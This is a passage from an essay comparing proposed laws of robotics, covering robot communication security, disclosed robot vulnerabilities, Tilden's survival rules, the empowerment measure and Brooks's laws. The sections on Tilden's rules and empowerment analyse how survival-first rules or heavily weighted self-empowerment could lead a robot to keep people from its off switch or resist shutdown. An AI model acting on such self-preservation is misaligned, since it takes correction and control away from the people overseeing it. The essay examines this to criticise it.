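*A New Law of Robotics*, by Gourley and Melia, proposed a fourth law equal in rank to Asimov's: "There will be no unauthorized access of any robot communications." Gourley is a former naval intelligence officer who became chief technology officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. He and Melia were thinking mainly of drones, which communicate continuously in flight, often with little or no protection. After Hurricane Harvey struck the Houston area in 2017, emergency services and companies used drones to inspect damaged property and infrastructure, including oil and gas plants and power lines. An intruder who could send commands to such a drone could take it over, and one who could receive its pictures would learn where the power grid was damaged.

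These two dangers call for different protections. *Secrecy* means that outsiders cannot read a message. *Authenticity* means that the receiver can be sure the message came from the claimed sender and that nobody altered it on the way. Gourley and Melia described both dangers but favoured the one-time pad, a form of encryption that provides only secrecy.

A one-time pad combines each bit of a message with a random bit that the sender and receiver have shared in advance and will never use again. If *m* is the message bit and *k* is the key bit, the sender transmits

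*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*,

where ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The receiver recovers the message by combining *c* with *k* again.

Suppose 0 means "land" and 1 means "climb" in a drone's commands. An eavesdropper who picks up a 1 knows that the operator sent either "land" with a key bit of 1 or "climb" with a key bit of 0. The key bit is random, so the transmission doesn't help her tell which, however powerful her computer is. This is why Gourley and Melia could call the method mathematically unbreakable.

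But if somebody changes the transmitted bit on its way to the drone, the drone computes

(*c* ⊕ 1) ⊕ *k* = *m* ⊕ 1,

which is the opposite order. "Land" becomes "climb" and "climb" becomes "land", and the person who changed it never learned which one the operator sent. The encryption has kept the order perfectly secret, and the drone has still obeyed a false one.

The usual remedy is an authentication tag, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a second secret key. The drone does the same calculation and rejects the order if the results differ. With a well-designed 64-bit tag, a forger who guesses has one chance in 2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 billion billion. Each order also needs a number so that the drone can reject a genuine "climb" that someone has recorded and sent again later. Tags also protect unencrypted orders from unnoticed changes. Anyone can still read those orders,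 but a lawnmower may not need secrecy.

The one-time pad also needs as much random key as the data it encrypts. A drone that sends video at 5 million bits a second for half an hour transmits 9 billion bits, so it needs about 1.1 gigabytes of key. Somebody has to load that key into both the drone and its ground station before the flight and keep it secret. Gourley and Melia argued that the method needs little power, which is true of the calculation itself. But Melia was a vice-president of QuintessenceLabs, which makes quantum random number generators, and one-time pads consume random numbers in bulk. Her job is a reason for caution about the claim that drones need this method rather than ordinary encryption with tags, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

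### A rule or an outcome?

The First Law restricts a robot's own actions, but "There will be no unauthorized access" describes an outcome, much as "there will be no burglaries" would. It assigns no one a duty, and whether it holds depends partly on what intruders do. A drone cannot obey it by trying harder, because recording the drone's radio signals leaves no trace on the drone. Manufacturers can do much more, but they cannot guarantee the result either. Andreas Makris, a researcher who has found several serious flaws in robots, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, "There will never be a 100 percent secure system."

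An outcome can still be a useful target, but it does not separate careful manufacturers from careless ones if all of them will eventually miss it. Rules that people can follow would be more specific. They could require designers to make a robot reject any order it cannot authenticate, and require manufacturers to give each robot its own secret key and answer reports of flaws within a fixed number of days. An inspector could check all of these, and European law has begun to impose security duties of this kind.

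The law also requires someone to decide who is authorised, which Gourley and Melia did not do. London's amendments name the owner, but they depend on the robot being able to tell when an order really comes from her. Each proposal therefore needs the other. A robot that obeyed anyone who spoke to it would be vulnerable to the thief with the van even if its communications were perfectly protected.

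### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Some commercial robots did not check who was connecting to them. The Chinese company Unitree installed a remote-access service on its Go1 robot dog without telling customers. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), anyone who found the service could, without logging in, see the dogs' locations and watch live video from those that were online. If the owner had never changed the factory password, an intruder could also control the dog. Unitree shut the service down. It said that hackers had illegally obtained a management key and that its newer models were unaffected.

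Those newer models had a different flaw. In September 2025 Makris and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, disclosed that a stranger within Bluetooth range could take complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. These robots tried to authenticate users, but a stranger could pass the check. The researchers warned that one compromised robot could take over others nearby without human help. IEEE Spectrum reports that they had contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

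The Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces, lacked almost every protection described above. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, warned in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) that an outsider could impersonate the robot's control station and take full control. A second INCIBE advisory, also titled *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), covered a later version of the control app. Anybody on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. The robot also could not verify that messages were authentic, so an intruder could disconnect the operator and prevent her from regaining control. These conditions make Murphy and Woods's smooth transfer of control impossible. Both advisories stated that nobody had reported a fix.

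Factory robots have had similar security flaws. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, warned that an intruder on the same network could, without logging in, take over the controller of an arm running its PolyScope 5 software. The company rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. SecurityWeek reports that version 5.25.1 fixed it.

In other cases, the company's servers authenticated users properly but did not check what they were allowed to access. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a games controller. DJI's servers accepted him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and gave him access to their live cameras (Lichtenberg, 2026). DroneXL (2026) concluded that the fault was in the permissions, not the encryption. Even a one-time pad between each vacuum and the servers would not have helped, because the servers were sending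 the pictures to the wrong person.

DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that an internal review found the problem in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. Keller (2026), in *Unauthorised persons had access to new DJI vacuum robots*, reported on 18 February that the company had fixed the problem, though DroneXL had written a day earlier that another flaw had not yet been fixed.

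Shark's vacuum cleaners had much the same fault. A researcher found that the digital credentials from one vacuum also worked on others. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that on some models he could reach the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He tested this only on two vacuums he had bought, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed it on its servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

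Unitree's servers had the same flaw with the G1 EDU, a version of its humanoid. They checked that a user had a valid account but not that the user owned the robot. The researcher Olivier Laflamme combined this with other flaws to take control of the computer that moves the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree responded better this time, adding the ownership check in July, before Laflamme published his findings. He praised its quick response and received $6,700 in rewards. Modern Robotics & A.I. adds that Unitree released new software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not tested it.

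An intruder can do harm without moving a robot. Azdoufal also gained access to what appeared to be the entire active fleet of 68,000 Eiliko toy robots, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026). He could read 13 million conversations, and the data included more than 31,000 children's profiles. One reporter's toy had said, "Your secrets are safe with me." In a later test, Azdoufal changed that toy's memory so that it said the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. The manufacturer, Energize Lab, would not answer questions about the exposure.

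These cases show what intruders could have done, but in most of them nobody knows whether anyone did it. They are also a poor guide to which manufacturers are least secure. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot-security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. More expensive robots may have just as many flaws that nobody has looked for. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity.

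A public database launched on 2 December 2026 holds 255 records of flaws specific to robots, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. An intruder could exploit 167 of them over a network without logging in or needing a user to do anything. The compilers found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 flaws, or about half, compared with 90 per cent for flaws in AI software. Some manufacturers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true share is probably higher.

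Security repairs are the hardest case for London's amendments. SharkNinja could protect every vacuum at once because it had kept control of the servers. But new software for the robot itself is an order from a third party, so under the seventh amendment the manufacturer would need each owner's permission to install it. An owner who never answered would keep a vulnerable robot. If a compromised robot can take over others nearby, the neighbours would share the risk. Owners could reasonably insist on knowing about every update and refusing new features, but they have a much weaker claim to refuse a security repair.

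## Rules that keep the machine working: Tilden's survival rules and empowerment

A robot needs power to keep working, but none of the rules described so far mentions its power supply. The closest is Asimov's Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself but ranks that duty last. In the early 1990s the robot builder Mark Tilden wrote three rules that put the robot's survival first and don't mention people. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), the computer scientists Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed a quantity called empowerment, which a robot could calculate for itself and for the people around it, so that one measure would cover both its own working order and their safety.

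### Three rules for wild machines

Tilden had tried Asimov's laws on his early robots and later called those robots "wimpy". The First Law could well make a robot with poor sensors timid, because almost any movement might injure someone it hasn't noticed.

Tilden (1993), in *The Evolution of Functional Robo-Ecologies*, wrote that Asimov's laws make "good fiction, but alas, lousy robots". His own rules were:

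1. A robot "must protect its existence at all costs".
2. It "must obtain and maintain access to a power source".
3. It "must continually search for better power sources".

He also shortened the rules to "Protect thy ass", "Feed thy ass" and "Look for better real-estate". Tilden wanted "wild" machines rather than servants, so the rules don't cover orders or injuries.

He and his colleague Brosl Hasslacher soon produced another version, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) restate in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. A machine must protect its existence, "acquire more energy than it exerts", and show directed motion. An engineer can check the energy rule with a meter. For example, a small robot with 100 square centimetres of solar cell that is 7 per cent efficient would get about 0.7 watts in full sunlight. If walking uses 0.6 watts, it can walk all day. In a room with a hundredth of the light,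 it would collect 0.007 watts, enough to walk for about one second in every 86. Tilden's circuits suited such a low power supply because they drew very little current while they stored charge, then released it to the motor in a burst.

### Walking without a computer

Tilden built his robots from resistors, capacitors and transistors of the kind sold in hobby shops (Trachtman, *Redefining Robots*). Most had no processor and no program. *The Design of "Living" Biomech Machines* (Tilden, 1997) describes the alternative, a "nervous network" of a few electronic oscillators that switch on and off in a rhythm and drive the leg motors. The oscillators affect one another's timing, and the load on the motors affects them all. When a leg catches on a stone, its motor works harder, the rhythm changes, and the robot shifts into a different gait that may free it, without anyone having to program that gait.

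Twelve transistors were enough for the core of a four-legged walker. One such machine, Walkman, weighed 0.7 kilograms, had five touch sensors and two light sensors, and could stop, walk or dig. By 1997 Tilden had built more than 200 machines, and some had run continuously for over seven years.

Nothing in a circuit of a dozen transistors stands for "existence" or "power source", so the machine cannot consult rules about them. SPIE's *Light Constructions* describes the machines as having no knowledge of the world and no way to acquire any. In 1997, however, Tilden wrote that they remember and use what they remember. In a later interview with Joanne Pransky, he called the process "annealing" rather than learning, meaning that the network settles into a movement that works. In practice, his rules were therefore advice to the builder to make the body tough, give it a solar cell, and wire it to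 turn towards the light.

In *Autonomous Biomorphic Robots as Platforms for Sensors*, Tilden, Hasslacher and colleagues (1996) wanted to first build robots whose only purpose was to survive, and then add useful tasks. Their example is a solar-powered bug that wanders an apartment looking for light and pushes a small brush, dusting the floor as it goes. This is a simple way to get useful work from a robot whose rules don't require any. But the bug would mostly dust the bright parts of the floor, and its owner could not tell it to clean under the bed.

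A field test at the Yuma Test Range showed that seven years of operation in milder conditions was weak evidence of how well robots would survive in a desert. The team took six robots into full sunlight, where temperatures near the ground were 52 to 66 degrees Celsius. The solar cells degraded in the heat, and every solar-powered robot failed. The simpler walkers dug themselves into the sand or caught their feet between stones. The best walker on rough ground ran on a battery, so it still needed someone to recharge it, a dependence that Tilden's rules were meant to end.

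Tilden's *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines* (1995) proposed using tougher versions to clear minefields. A 40-pound walking robot would step on mines with more than 80 pounds of force, lose a leg or two, and keep going. Scaling up from existing prototypes, Tilden guessed that one machine could sweep an acre with 99 per cent accuracy in a month of sunny weather. In a field with 200 mines, that would leave two in unknown locations.

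The proposal also seems to conflict with his rules, since a robot that protected its existence at all costs would stay out of a minefield. Tilden's plan avoided this problem because his machines could not detect that they were in one. People would keep them there with tethers, fences or beacons.

He went on to design toys, including the humanoid Robosapien, and gave up most of the wildness of his earlier robots. He told Pransky that analog control needs far too much tuning for mass production and that customers want a robot to be predictable out of the box. So he built an analog prototype, and his engineers recorded its movements for a cheap digital controller. Robosapien could walk for more than 20 hours on ordinary alkaline batteries, which a person had to supply.

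### Survival and the off switch

The rule that a robot must protect its existence "at all costs" makes no exception for an owner who wants to turn it off, though it might allow this, since switching a robot off doesn't destroy it. The rule about power does not allow it, because an unplugged robot has lost access to its power source. A robot that could understand and follow both rules would have a reason to keep people away from the switch. Tilden's insects were harmless in this respect, since anyone could pick one up, but the same rules would be dangerous in a strong machine that could plan.

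Tilden's rules would also make the hospital robot a poor worker. It would abandon its round whenever it found a better socket, and nothing in the rules would stop it from unplugging a ventilator to use its socket. Murphy and Woods addressed part of this problem by allowing a robot to protect itself only in ways that let people take control.

Tilden was still right that a robot needs power before it can do anything else. But a robot can maintain itself before doing other work without putting self-maintenance above everything else in a conflict. A robotic lawnmower might need 10 watt-hours to drive back to its charger. Its designer could make it head back when 20 watt-hours remain, but also make it stop immediately, wherever it is, when somebody presses the stop button. The mower would normally keep itself charged, but it would stay stopped after someone pressed the button, even if its battery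 ran out.

### Empowerment as a number

Salge and Polani set Tilden's laws aside because they wanted robots to be servants and companions, and those laws are for machines that live for themselves. They also wanted to avoid rules written in words, which robots in 2017 could not follow. AI models can now follow such rules, but the words are as ambiguous as before, so a numerical measure would still be useful if it worked.

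Their measure, empowerment, dates from a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry into what it later senses:

*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′)

- *A* is the agent's action, or its sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps. That number is the *time horizon*.
- *S*′ is what the agent's sensors register at the end of those steps.
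- *I*(*A*; *S*′) is the *mutual information* between the two, in bits. It measures how much an observer who saw only the final sensor reading would learn about which actions the agent had taken.
- *p*(*a*) is the probability of each action, and "max" means that the calculation uses whichever probabilities make the mutual information largest.

For example, a robot on a square grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and its only sensor reports its position. In the open, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two moves, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. A robot that can only stay put has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, whether walls surround it, its motor is dead, or somebody has switched it off.

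The corner also shows why the formula takes a maximum. If the robot picked its five actions equally often, it would stay in place three times out of five, because two of the moves run into walls, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. Picking the actions so that all three squares come up equally often raises it to 1.58 bits, the highest value possible in that corner.

Unreliable parts also lower empowerment. A robot with two actions, left and right, has one bit of empowerment when its wheels work properly. If a worn wheel sends it the wrong way one time in ten, its empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the wheel sends it the wrong way half the time, its sensor reading no longer depends on the action it chose, and its empowerment is zero. A drop in empowerment can therefore warn of a breakdown before the robot stops altogether, if the robot's model of its wheels is up to date.

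The robot works out which state each available action would lead to, calculates that state's empowerment, and takes the action with the highest result. It picks actions with equal chance only in the calculation, not when it moves. In Salge and Polani's example, an agent beside a cliff may gain from having the option to jump, but it will not jump if the fall would break it. If its footing is uncertain, it also moves back a little from the edge.

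### Three quantities for three laws

When a person and a robot are in the same room, the same formula gives three quantities, depending on whose actions and whose sensors it uses.

| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Closest of Asimov's laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's | The person's | First: do not injure people or let them come to harm |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's | Second: obey |
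| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third: protect itself |

The robot chooses actions that raise all three. A dead person has no empowerment, and the robot reduces a living person's empowerment by blocking their way, so raising human empowerment means protecting people and not obstructing them. Transfer empowerment rises when the person can affect the robot, so the robot has a reason to stay within reach and respond consistently. The person can then learn its responses and use gestures as commands.

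This falls well short of obedience, because the calculation measures how consistently the robot responds to a person, not whether it does what the person meant. A robot that turned left every time its owner pointed right would score as well as one that turned right. Like the Second Law, the formula also doesn't distinguish between people, so a thief who has learned the gestures has as much influence through the robot as its owner does.

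Salge and Polani support the proposal with small simulations and earlier experiments. In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's path but cannot hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises it would go there even without a rule about lasers. The effect appears only when the person is close enough to the barrier to use the gap. The person's empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them and gets in their way.

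Other results come from a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion accompanies a player. When two enemies threatened the companion, it first saved itself, while the player took minor damage, and then killed both enemies. When the player had a bow, the companion stayed out of the line of fire because its model treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting it. The researchers reduced this avoidance by having the companion assume that the player would not kill it. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment did not follow the player through a narrow corridor, where it would have had fewer moves. Adding transfer empowerment, in this case from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, solved that problem.

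In one experiment, a physical robot followed a person around a room. It stayed clear of walls and avoided a tight passage between itself and the person, as the measure predicts. But its makers had programmed it directly to follow the person and left the person's behaviour out of its model, so the experiment tested only robot empowerment. None of these demonstrations measured how often the method prevents an injury or keeps a real machine running.

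### The weights and the shutdown zone

Another of Salge and Polani's simulations includes an off switch that shuts the robot down whenever it comes within a set distance of the person. The robot's own empowerment falls to zero inside that zone, so a robot maximizing only its own empowerment should keep away from people. Transfer empowerment favours staying close, because at the edge of the zone the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it.

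Whether the robot stays near the person or leaves depends on the weights. Suppose that near the person, the robot has 1.58 bits of empowerment and the person has 1 bit of influence over it, while farther away the robot has 2.32 bits and the person has no influence over it. The person's own empowerment is the same in both places. With equal weights, the near position scores 2.58 and the far one 2.32, so the robot stays. Doubling the weight on the robot's own empowerment changes the scores to 4.16 and 4.64, so it leaves. Speedy's makers made the same kind of change when they strengthened his Third Law.

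A strict ranking would avoid this failure but cause another. Nearly every action changes human empowerment by a tiny amount, so a robot that always put it first would never act on the other two quantities. Salge and Polani ask whether a robot should scratch one person to prevent the destruction of every robot on earth. Salge and Polani think the Three Laws are wrong to forbid this, because people would later miss the robots badly.

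They suggest that the ranking might arise on its own if robots looked far enough ahead. A robot that maximised human empowerment over years would keep itself in working order because people will need it, and would stay responsive because that extends what people can do. This is a conjecture, and it recalls the Machines of "The Evitable Conflict", which protected themselves for the good of mankind. A robot that predicted great benefits from its own survival would have grounds to resist being switched off, even if its prediction was wrong and the people trying to switch it off knew better.

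The measure also doesn't require a robot to finish anything. Salge and Polani offer robot empowerment as a guide to reliability because a robot with many options is ready for many demands. But a hospital robot waiting at a junction of four corridors with a full battery would have many options even if it never delivered any blood. They treat the measure as secondary to the robot's main task, so someone still has to specify that task. If a wheel started to jam, the robot's empowerment would fall, but a designer would have to add an alarm to alert the night staff.

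### People who want fewer options

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome equally, including the ones a person dreads. Suppose the party-goer who asked her robot to keep her car keys has three ways to get home with them (1.58 bits) and two without them (1 bit). Over a horizon of a few minutes, a robot that maximises her empowerment should give the keys back as soon as she can reach for them. Over a horizon of a day, it might keep them, since a fatal crash would leave her with no options. A longer horizon does not help with a monk who wants a plain life for its own sake, or a tired person who wants someone else to choose dinner, because having fewer options still lowers their empowerment.

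The definition also does not account for what people know. A control panel with 1,000 unlabelled buttons, each with a different effect, offers almost 10 bits, and one with eight labelled buttons offers 3, but most people would have more real control with the eight. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the 2017 approach more generally for leaving out people's limited rationality and whether they attain their goals.

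The measure does, however, handle personal choice better than the First Law in one respect. Suppose an older man wants to go for a steep walk. If the robot bars the door, he has 3 bits of empowerment. If it lets him go, he has a 95 per cent chance of 6 bits and a 5 per cent chance of a broken hip and 1 bit, which averages 5.75. The robot should therefore open the door, whereas Asimov's clause about inaction would require it to keep the door shut. The figures are invented, and the answer depends on them, but the calculation at least gives the walk some value.

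Salge and Polani point out that the human capacities a robot protects also depend on which senses it models the person as having. In their simulations, the person senses only his own position. A robot with that model would have no reason to avoid breaking his finger, since he could still walk wherever he liked.

### Several people, one robot

When one person gains control over a shared thing, another often loses it. If Ann wants a door locked and Ben wants it open, the robot cannot give both of them control of the door. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is about this conflict. Adding up everyone's bits doesn't settle it fairly. Suppose one action by the robot leaves Ann with 4 bits and Ben with 1, and another leaves each of them with 2.4. The totals are 5 and 4.8, so the sum favours Ann. If the robot adds the square roots instead, which gives more weight to whoever has least,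 the totals are 3 and 3.1, and the even split scores higher. Somebody has to make the ethical choice between these formulas.

The 2017 proposal's calculation fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so the agents cannot react to one another along the way, and Salge and Polani say they had not treated true multi-agent empowerment. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaces the measure with one that accounts for what people know and expect, and combines the results for many people over time. It is meant to give an AI agent reasons to follow orders, accept correction, avoid irreversible changes, and protect both people and itself. *A Fair Objective* also proposes a fair total of people's power.

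Neither kind of total distinguishes a resident from a burglar unless someone builds that distinction in. Locking the front door reduces the burglar's options and barely changes the resident's, so a robot that counted both people equally would leave it unlocked. The robot also needs to know who is authorised to come in.

### The cost of looking ahead

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the time horizon. The robot on the grid has 5 actions, so it has 125 sequences of three steps and about 9.8 million of ten. If it moves once a second and looks a minute ahead, it has 5⁶⁰, or roughly 10⁴², sequences. On an empty grid, it could instead count the 7,321 squares it can reach in that time, which gives 12.8 bits, but this shortcut doesn't work in a hospital corridor with people, doors and a lift.

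Salge and Polani list several approximations. A robot can test a random sample of action sequences, which works well only if actions have predictable results and the possibilities don't spread out too much. It can extend only the sequences that have led somewhere distinct so far. It can also treat its surroundings as a simple noisy channel, or use a neural network to estimate the answer. Except for some of the neural methods, all of these still need a model that predicts what each action will do. For human empowerment, the robot must also recognise people and know what they can do and perceive. Looking only a short way ahead takes the least computation, but a robot that looks three seconds ahead can stop someone from stepping into a pit without being able to account for the later benefits of a vaccination.

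### Assistants that leave the decisions to people

Researchers working on AI assistants have found a way to avoid the heavy computation, at least for text. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write only what the programmer would almost certainly have written anyway. The method starts with code people have already written. A language model estimates how likely each next piece of text is, and the method keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write such stretches and stop where they end.

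Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next five pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.55. The product of the first four is 0.81, and including the fifth lowers it to 0.45. The assistant would write four pieces and leave the fifth to the programmer, who probably has a real decision to make there. Predictable text carries little empowerment because the programmer is hardly making a choice when she types it. Under certain assumptions, the method approximates an upper limit on the empowerment of each stretch of text, and the assistant doesn't have to guess what the program is for.

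This suits someone who wants to make the design decisions herself. It suits a beginner less well, since she may need most help where the assistant gives none. Predictable code can also be bad. If most programmers leave a factory password in place, an assistant trained this way will tend to do the same.

AI assistants that aim to please people may disempower them, in the ordinary sense of the word rather than the one measured in bits. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers the first large-scale evidence from real use that conversations with assistants carry a meaningful potential to do this. It warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may also train them to undermine people's power in the long term. A user who rates an assistant highly for making all her decisions would reinforce that behaviour. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would hand some of those decisions back,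 and she might well rate it lower.

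## Rodney Brooks's laws on appearance, failure and reliability

Neither Tilden's rules nor empowerment sets a success rate that a robot must reach. Rodney Brooks, who told Singer that he could not build Asimov's laws into a machine, does give a number. He co-founded iRobot and later started Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI, and his laws come from selling robots to people who expect them to work. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) dates the essay containing them to the end of July 2024. Slightly shortened, the laws set out by Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, are:

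1. A robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is". The robot must "deliver or slightly over deliver" on that promise, or people will not accept it.
2. Robots that share a space with people "must not take away from people's agency", meaning their ability to do what they need to do, "particularly when the robots are failing".
3. Robot technologies need "10+ years of steady improvement beyond lab demos" before they are cheap and well enough understood to work "99.9% of the time". Each further decade of improvement adds one more nine, so the next step is 99.99%.

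The law on appearance is advice to designers. The law on agency limits what a robot may do to the people around it, especially when the robot has broken down. The law on reliability is a forecast about how technology matures, so it may turn out to be false, but nobody can obey or break it.

### What a robot's shape promises

Brooks's example of a robot that lives up to its appearance is the Roomba, iRobot's vacuum cleaner. It is a flat disc, so it can turn on the spot without hitting anything it wasn't already touching, and it is low enough to clean under the overhang of kitchen cabinets. Its shape correctly suggests that it can't climb a step. It also has a handle, so the owner can see that she can pick it up.

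iRobot's PackBot, a remote-controlled military robot, has tracks like a small tank, which suggest that it can climb stairs and cross rubble. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in 2011, PackBots did both there. They also opened doors and pointed their cameras at pressure and temperature gauges in highly radioactive parts of the plant. Brooks told the interviewer Martin Ford that iRobot shipped six robots within 48 hours and trained the power company's staff to use them.

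Both robots came from Brooks's own company and succeeded, so they illustrate the law but don't test it. A test would need to include robots that failed because they looked too capable, and he names none. A manufacturer could easily measure whether a robot follows the law by showing it to 100 people, asking which of ten tasks it can do, and comparing their answers with what it actually does. If 80 of them expect a hospital robot with two large eyes to notice a person in its path, and it can't, the designer should remove the eyes or add the ability. In *Three Laws of Robot Design*, a colleague of Brooks credits him with a shorter version of the law, that a robot with eyes "had better be able to see".

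A robot's speech, like its shape, can lead people to expect abilities it lacks. If a plain cart speaks fluently, a nurse may assume that it will understand "not now, he's stopped breathing". In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks makes the related point that people who watch an AI system do one task immediately overestimate how well it will do others. The designer of a talking robot therefore has to match both its voice and its body to its abilities.

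### Robots in the way

Brooks's first example for the law on agency is a hospital robot that takes away dirty sheets and dishes. It is supposed to save nurses work, but if it doesn't recognise an emergency, it may block the corridor while they are pushing a critically ill patient to treatment. Even on a quiet day, it may wait in front of the lift doors, where everybody has to walk around it. Brooks names no hospital and gives no count of such incidents, so the only evidence for this example is his own account.

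Brooks's law still raises the question, which the earlier rules missed, of where a robot stops when it fails and whether anybody can move it. Murphy and Woods would have asked who was responsible for the robot that stopped in a corridor with its blood samples. If that robot stopped against the wall, the samples will be late, but if it stopped in the middle, it may also block a patient's bed unless a nurse can push it aside.

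Brooks explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that anyone in the building can redirect one of Robust.AI's warehouse robots by taking hold of its body or handlebar. The robot therefore does not authenticate the person, which is reasonable in a warehouse that strangers can't enter but riskier in a hospital that admits visitors. A designer could let anyone push a hospital robot a few metres but keep its sample drawer locked.

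Brooks's other example is driverless cars. He lives in San Francisco, where he saw them block junctions until a remote operator dealt with them. He also writes that they drove into fire scenes and stopped, sometimes on top of the hoses. Official records support most of this. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, August 2023) presents figures from the city's fire, police and transport departments. The city had received almost 600 incident reports since driverless service began, and thought these were probably a fraction of the total because the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. The fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference that year, or roughly one every four days. City records showed stops lasting from minutes to hours.

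One of those reports, quoted by the news site Mission Local, describes a driverless car that kept rolling towards the hoses at a fire in January. The car stopped after a firefighter shouted at it twice, banged on the bonnet and then smashed its window.

Brooks goes too far when he says that firefighters had no way to communicate with the cars. Waymo had a dedicated phone line for emergency workers and had already trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters. The trouble was that calling took too long, when a fire can double in size in a minute. Nicholson and colleagues pointed out that a human driver responds to eye contact and a wave of the hand, while an officer directing traffic can't safely leave a junction to discuss one car with a remote adviser.

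The problem continued after 2023. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In its letter to the companies, NHTSA rejected in advance the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases".

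All of this is consistent with good crash statistics. In *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, Maxwell (2026) reports that Waymo's cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause serious-injury crashes, according to the company's data, but that a CNN investigation found they disrupt emergency services in new ways. If a stalled car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in the car's crash record.

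### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car may first send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits for a reply. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55.

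Such a system can fail suddenly. Waymo has not published its own figures, but suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. They can keep up with 9 requests a minute, but at 12 the queue grows by 2 a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 12 minutes. Those cars also block others, which may then need help too.

In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo said the total included stops caused by ordinary traffic. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently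 confusing stops with cars. Its count of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's figures, because 63 is just under 4 per cent of 1,593.

A few stops caused much of the known harm, despite the 96 per cent recovery rate. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

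Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. The company also admitted that delayed replies to its cars had contributed, and described the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early days. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, however, Brooks (2026) thinks the requests look like a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it deployed so many cars.

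Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars which area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks when other drivers are behaving erratically. Whether it makes the cars safer depends on how well they handle dark junctions without help. The changes would not help a car that needed advice but could not connect to anyone. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and an earthquake could do the same.

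At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and accepted that emergency workers should not have to remove its cars. It would not disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had for each vehicle.

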